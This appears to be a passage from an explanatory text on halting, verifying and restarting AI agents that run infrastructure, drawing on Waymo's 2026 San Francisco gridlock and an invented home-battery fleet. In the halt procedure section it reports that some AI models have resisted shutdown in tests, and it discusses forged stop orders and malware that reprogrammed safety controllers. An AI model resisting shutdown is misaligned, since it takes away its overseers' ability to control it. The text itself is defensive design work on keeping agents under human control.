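On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the holiday fireworks. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic afterwards, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). More than 30 blocked the show's only parking area for hours, according to a photo caption in KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* Waymo blamed heavy congestion and unplanned road closures. Some cars ran out of battery while idling and had to wait for a tow, according to 箫雨's *美国自动驾驶出租车独立日趴窝Waymo回应*, a Chinese article based on Business Insider's coverage.

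Many people in the area also lost mobile phone service. Phil Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles, told ABC7 that a car without communications cannot get help. He added that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once.

A robotaxi needs a rule to leave a traffic jam while it still has enough power to do so, because extra assistants cannot recharge its battery. If a waiting car uses 3 kW for its computers, sensors and heating, 6 kWh will last two hours. The car should start looking for somewhere to park well before then, and the dispatcher should stop sending cars into the jam.

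Waymo said it was looking at ways to cope better with major disruptions but did not announce a specific change at the time. For Fleet Week in October, the city kept Waymo and its competitor Zoox out of a large area along the waterfront, the first time it had done so for that event. Keeping the cars out prevents a jam only when officials know about the crowd in advance, so it would not have helped in December.

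### Stopping 25 megawatts of batteries

In this invented example, the battery manufacturer's agent controls 5,000 home batteries across the region, including the district's 400. Each battery is supplying 5 kW, for a total of 25 MW, when the manufacturer finds a fault in the agent.

Stopping all 5,000 batteries at once would remove 25 MW instantly. Stopping them in ten groups of 500, one group every 30 seconds, would remove only 2.5 MW at a time, but the last group would stop four and a half minutes after the first. Until then, a faulty agent would still control some of the batteries.

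If P is the total power, n the number of groups and t the time between them, each step removes P/n. The energy supplied under the faulty agent's control during the halt is

E = P × t × (n − 1) / 2.

Here that is about 0.94 megawatt-hours, equal to running all 5,000 batteries for another 135 seconds. Twenty groups with the same spacing would halve each step to 1.25 MW, but the halt would take nine and a half minutes.

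The size of the step matters most on a small grid. Suppose an island's generators are producing 250 MW, with enough energy stored in their spinning parts to supply full output for four seconds. Losing 25 MW at once would make the frequency start falling by about 0.6 Hz per second. If nothing reacted, it would drop from 50 Hz to 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds. A 2.5 MW step would take 16 seconds to cause the same drop, which gives other generators much more time to respond.

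Losing 25 MW hardly affects the frequency of a continental grid, but it can overload local equipment. Suppose homes in one town are using 110 MW, the batteries supply 25 MW of it, and the town's transformer can carry 100 MW. Stopping every battery at once would immediately overload the transformer by 10 MW. Stopping them in groups would delay the overload until the seventh group stopped, after three minutes. The overload would still reach 10 MW, so the operator would have to use those three minutes to find another 10 MW or ask large users to cut back.

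An immediate stop is right when the agent is endangering someone, for example by feeding power into a line that a repair crew believes is dead. The same applies if an intruder has taken control, or if the agent is causing more disruption than the sudden loss of 25 MW would. A stop in stages is better when the fault is slow and the grid needs the power, for example when the agent is using up the charge families keep for power cuts. The manufacturer can also combine the two by stopping the batteries on the repair crew's line at once and the rest in groups.

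The choice is easier if each battery has its own simple controller. The manufacturer can block the faulty agent's commands to all 5,000 batteries within seconds, and the controllers can then lower the output over four and a half minutes without any decisions from the agent. But this is only as safe as the controllers. Perez describes malware found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, which attackers had designed to reprogram the safety controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. Investigators discovered it only because it accidentally caused a shutdown. The agent's network should therefore have no way to change a battery controller's fallback settings.

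### A halt, step by step

Suppose an engineer at the district's utility decides at 18:04 to halt the power line's arbiter. The control room could follow these steps:

1. Verify the order. The engineer is on duty and at the control desk, so a staff card and a code are enough.
2. Withdraw the agent's access. The line's controller stops accepting commands from the arbiter's account.
3. Start the fallback. The controller applies the fixed priority list.
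4. Confirm the result from independent readings. A current sensor that the arbiter does not use should show the load falling within a minute.
5. Tell the other operators. The bus, charging, cold-store and battery companies receive a message that the priority list is in force.
6. Preserve the records. Staff copy the activity logs, the software version and the data the arbiter was using.

Some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests, so a halt must not depend on the agent's cooperation. Perez explains that a model only produces output, which conventional programs turn into actions. Revoking a password or cutting a connection therefore works whatever the model writes.

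Withdrawing access may not stop an agent immediately. Changing a password may not end an open session, and the arbiter may have sent the 18:05 allowances before the engineer acted. The controller should delete any waiting commands and refuse new ones, which is safer than relying on the arbiter's side to stop sending them. The cold-store agent shares the buyer's email account, so blocking its access also locks out the buyer.

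The fallback should start automatically when the arbiter's commands stop, because even a minute without allocation could leave the line overloaded. For the same reason, the engineer should be able to carry out the second and third steps with a single action.

Independent readings are useful only if staff believe them. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded in the control room during a release of toxic gas. Staff attributed them to a familiar problem with condensation in the pipes, and four workers died. The utility's procedure should therefore require the engineer to disconnect the car chargers, without first investigating the cause, if the sensor still shows more than 7.6 MW after a minute.

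The district's message to other operators should be sent automatically and be readable by software. Otherwise the charging company's agent might interpret a sudden loss of power as a reason to request more. Railways have automated a similar warning. Under the 1898 rules, the guard of a stalled train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless a signal box was closer, laying detonators on the rail. Crews can now clip a wire across the rails instead, which automatically turns the signals behind the train to danger.

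Preserving records comes last so that it never delays the other steps, but it must happen soon because a vendor that restarts or updates the arbiter may erase the evidence of what went wrong. It is safer to copy the logs continuously to a computer that neither the arbiter nor its vendor can change.

### Checking that a stop order is genuine

Anyone who can forge a stop order could, for example, switch off a flood-warning agent during a storm. Checking that each order is genuine helps prevent this, but a faulty agent keeps running during the check.

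Checking an order sent from one computer to another takes almost no time. Each order carries a digital signature, a time and a serial number. The signature identifies the sender, and the time and serial number let the receiver reject a genuine order that an attacker has recorded and sent again. The slow checks are usually on people who telephone and claim to be police officers.

The operator can often obey a halt order first and check it afterwards. In the earlier example, a faulty signal agent costs the public €48,000 an hour, and halting a sound one costs €2,000 an hour. Suppose it takes two minutes to call back and confirm an order. Waiting would cost €1,600 if the order was genuine, while obeying at once would cost €67 if it was false. Obeying first is cheaper unless there are more than 24 false orders for every genuine one.

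Obeying a halt order before verifying it works only when a wrongful halt does little harm and is easy to reverse. An unverified caller might be able to halt the agent at one junction, but not across all 30. The duty officer should confirm any order to halt the flood-warning agent on a stormy night before obeying it. An order to restart an agent should always go through the full check, since waiting another ten minutes rarely does much harm when the fallback is working.

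These checks should not depend on the phone network. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the December outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo told a hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews. The district should be able to halt each important agent in at least one way that needs neither a phone nor the internet. For a single junction, a key switch inside the signal cabinet would be enough, because an officer who can unlock the cabinet has already shown sufficient authority to halt the agent there.

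Emergency crews also need to know that such a switch works. In a letter quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Mayor Daniel Lurie cited reports that manual overrides on Waymo's cars "did not work as designed" on 4 July. He called for a working override and proof that the cars can handle large incidents. But the state regulates robotaxis, and KQED notes that the mayor has little authority to set standards for them.

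### Practising the halt

The better an agent works, the less practice people get at working without it. If the arbiter needs halting once a year and twelve engineers share the shifts, each will halt it about once every twelve years. Few would remember the procedure, let alone how to allocate power manually.

Each engineer could therefore practise every three months. Some drills can use a simulator, but at least one a year should halt the real arbiter on a mild evening, when the line has power to spare. The utility should measure the time from the order to the independent reading that confirms the halt, and share the result with the other companies on the line. The engineer should then run the line without the arbiter for several hours. A five-minute drill would not reveal a problem like the one on 4 July, when cars ran out of power because they had waited so long.

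The drills should also vary what fails. The phones could be down in one, and in another the engineer could find that the timetable in the signal controllers dates from before a new school opened. The bus and charging companies should join some drills, because a fallback that works on the utility's screens may leave the depot's staff unsure which buses to charge.

By December 2025, Waymo had trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars. The training is valuable, but it can't show that an override will work on a crowded street without phone service. The city could test this by asking a firefighter to move a parked robotaxi whose data connection is switched off.

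Drills can go wrong, as when Hawaii sent out a false missile alert during an exercise. Staff who practise halting the flood-warning agent should use a copy that can't message the public, and a second officer should keep watching the real river.

### Restarting an agent

The pressure to restart begins as soon as an agent stops, especially if the fallback is slower or more expensive. Perez finds that AI laws contain very little on when a halted system may resume, but aviation has a well-developed approach. After grounding the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, American regulators made its return depend on changes to its software and pilot training rather than on a set date. In November 2020 they listed the work that each aircraft needed before it could fly again. When they grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 over battery fires, they required airlines to modify the batteries before flights resumed. In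 both cases regulators wanted proof that the danger was gone, but they did not require the aircraft to stay on the ground until the accident investigation was complete.

A good first test of a repaired AI agent is to run both the old and new versions through the situation that caused the halt. The old version should fail and the new one should succeed. If the old version also succeeds, the engineers have not reproduced the fault and can't know whether they have fixed it.

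One successful replay does not show that an occasional fault has been fixed. Suppose the old software drove into one in every 200 closed roads it met. It would still have a 37% chance of passing 200 closures without a mistake, so a new version that passes 200 may be no better. The test would need about 600 closures to bring that chance down to 5%.

Waymo's return to the freeways shows why installing a software update is not enough evidence that halted agents are safe to restart. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that, at the end of July 2026, the company's cars were about to return to San Francisco Bay Area freeways after a six-week recall. Waymo had updated the software to handle road closures and construction zones better. But on 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways, and its spokesperson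 told KQED that they had repeatedly entered active construction zones.

The person who approves a restart should not be the one who loses money while the agent is off. The vendor supplies the evidence, and a manager responsible for safety at the operator decides. The engineer who ordered the halt should have the chance to object in writing. If a regulator ordered the halt, it should also have to agree to the restart. An emergency order may expire after a fixed time, but its expiry should only remove the legal ban, not switch the agent back on.

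Having two regulators can complicate a restart. A California robotaxi company needs permits from both the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission. The commission has asked whether its staff should be able to restore a suspended permit once the department has restored its own and the company has shown how it solved the problem. Waymo supports this and wants a formal application only in unusual cases. Letting staff decide would avoid weeks of duplicated work but remove a second check on the evidence. A reasonable compromise would let staff decide after a first suspension and require a formal application if the same fault returns.

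The agent should also return in stages. For the 5,000 home batteries, the manufacturer and the utility could agree on these:

| Stage | Batteries under the agent's control | Largest output | Minimum time | What it needs to move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | None | 0 | One week | No decision that repeats the fault |
| Small trial | 50 | 0.25 MW | One week | Meter readings that match the agent's commands |
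| One group | 500 | 2.5 MW | Two weeks, with at least one cold evening | No unexplained change in demand, and a successful practice halt |
| Half the batteries | 2,500 | 12.5 MW | Two weeks | The same, with the utility's agreement |
| All the batteries | 5,000 | 25 MW | – | A review after three months |

If the fault reappears at any stage, the manufacturer halts the agent and the sequence starts again from silent running.

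Restarting everything at once could be more disruptive than the halt. If the fault left the batteries empty, the agent may try to recharge all 5,000 immediately. Batteries that were supplying 25 MW before the halt would then be drawing 25 MW, a difference of 50 MW. The agent also needs fresh data before its first decision, because its last reading of each battery may be several days old.

A halt also lets the operator measure what the agent contributes. If the district's lights run on their timetable for two weeks and average waits rise by only a second or two, the city can take its time over the restart or decide that the agent is not worth restoring.
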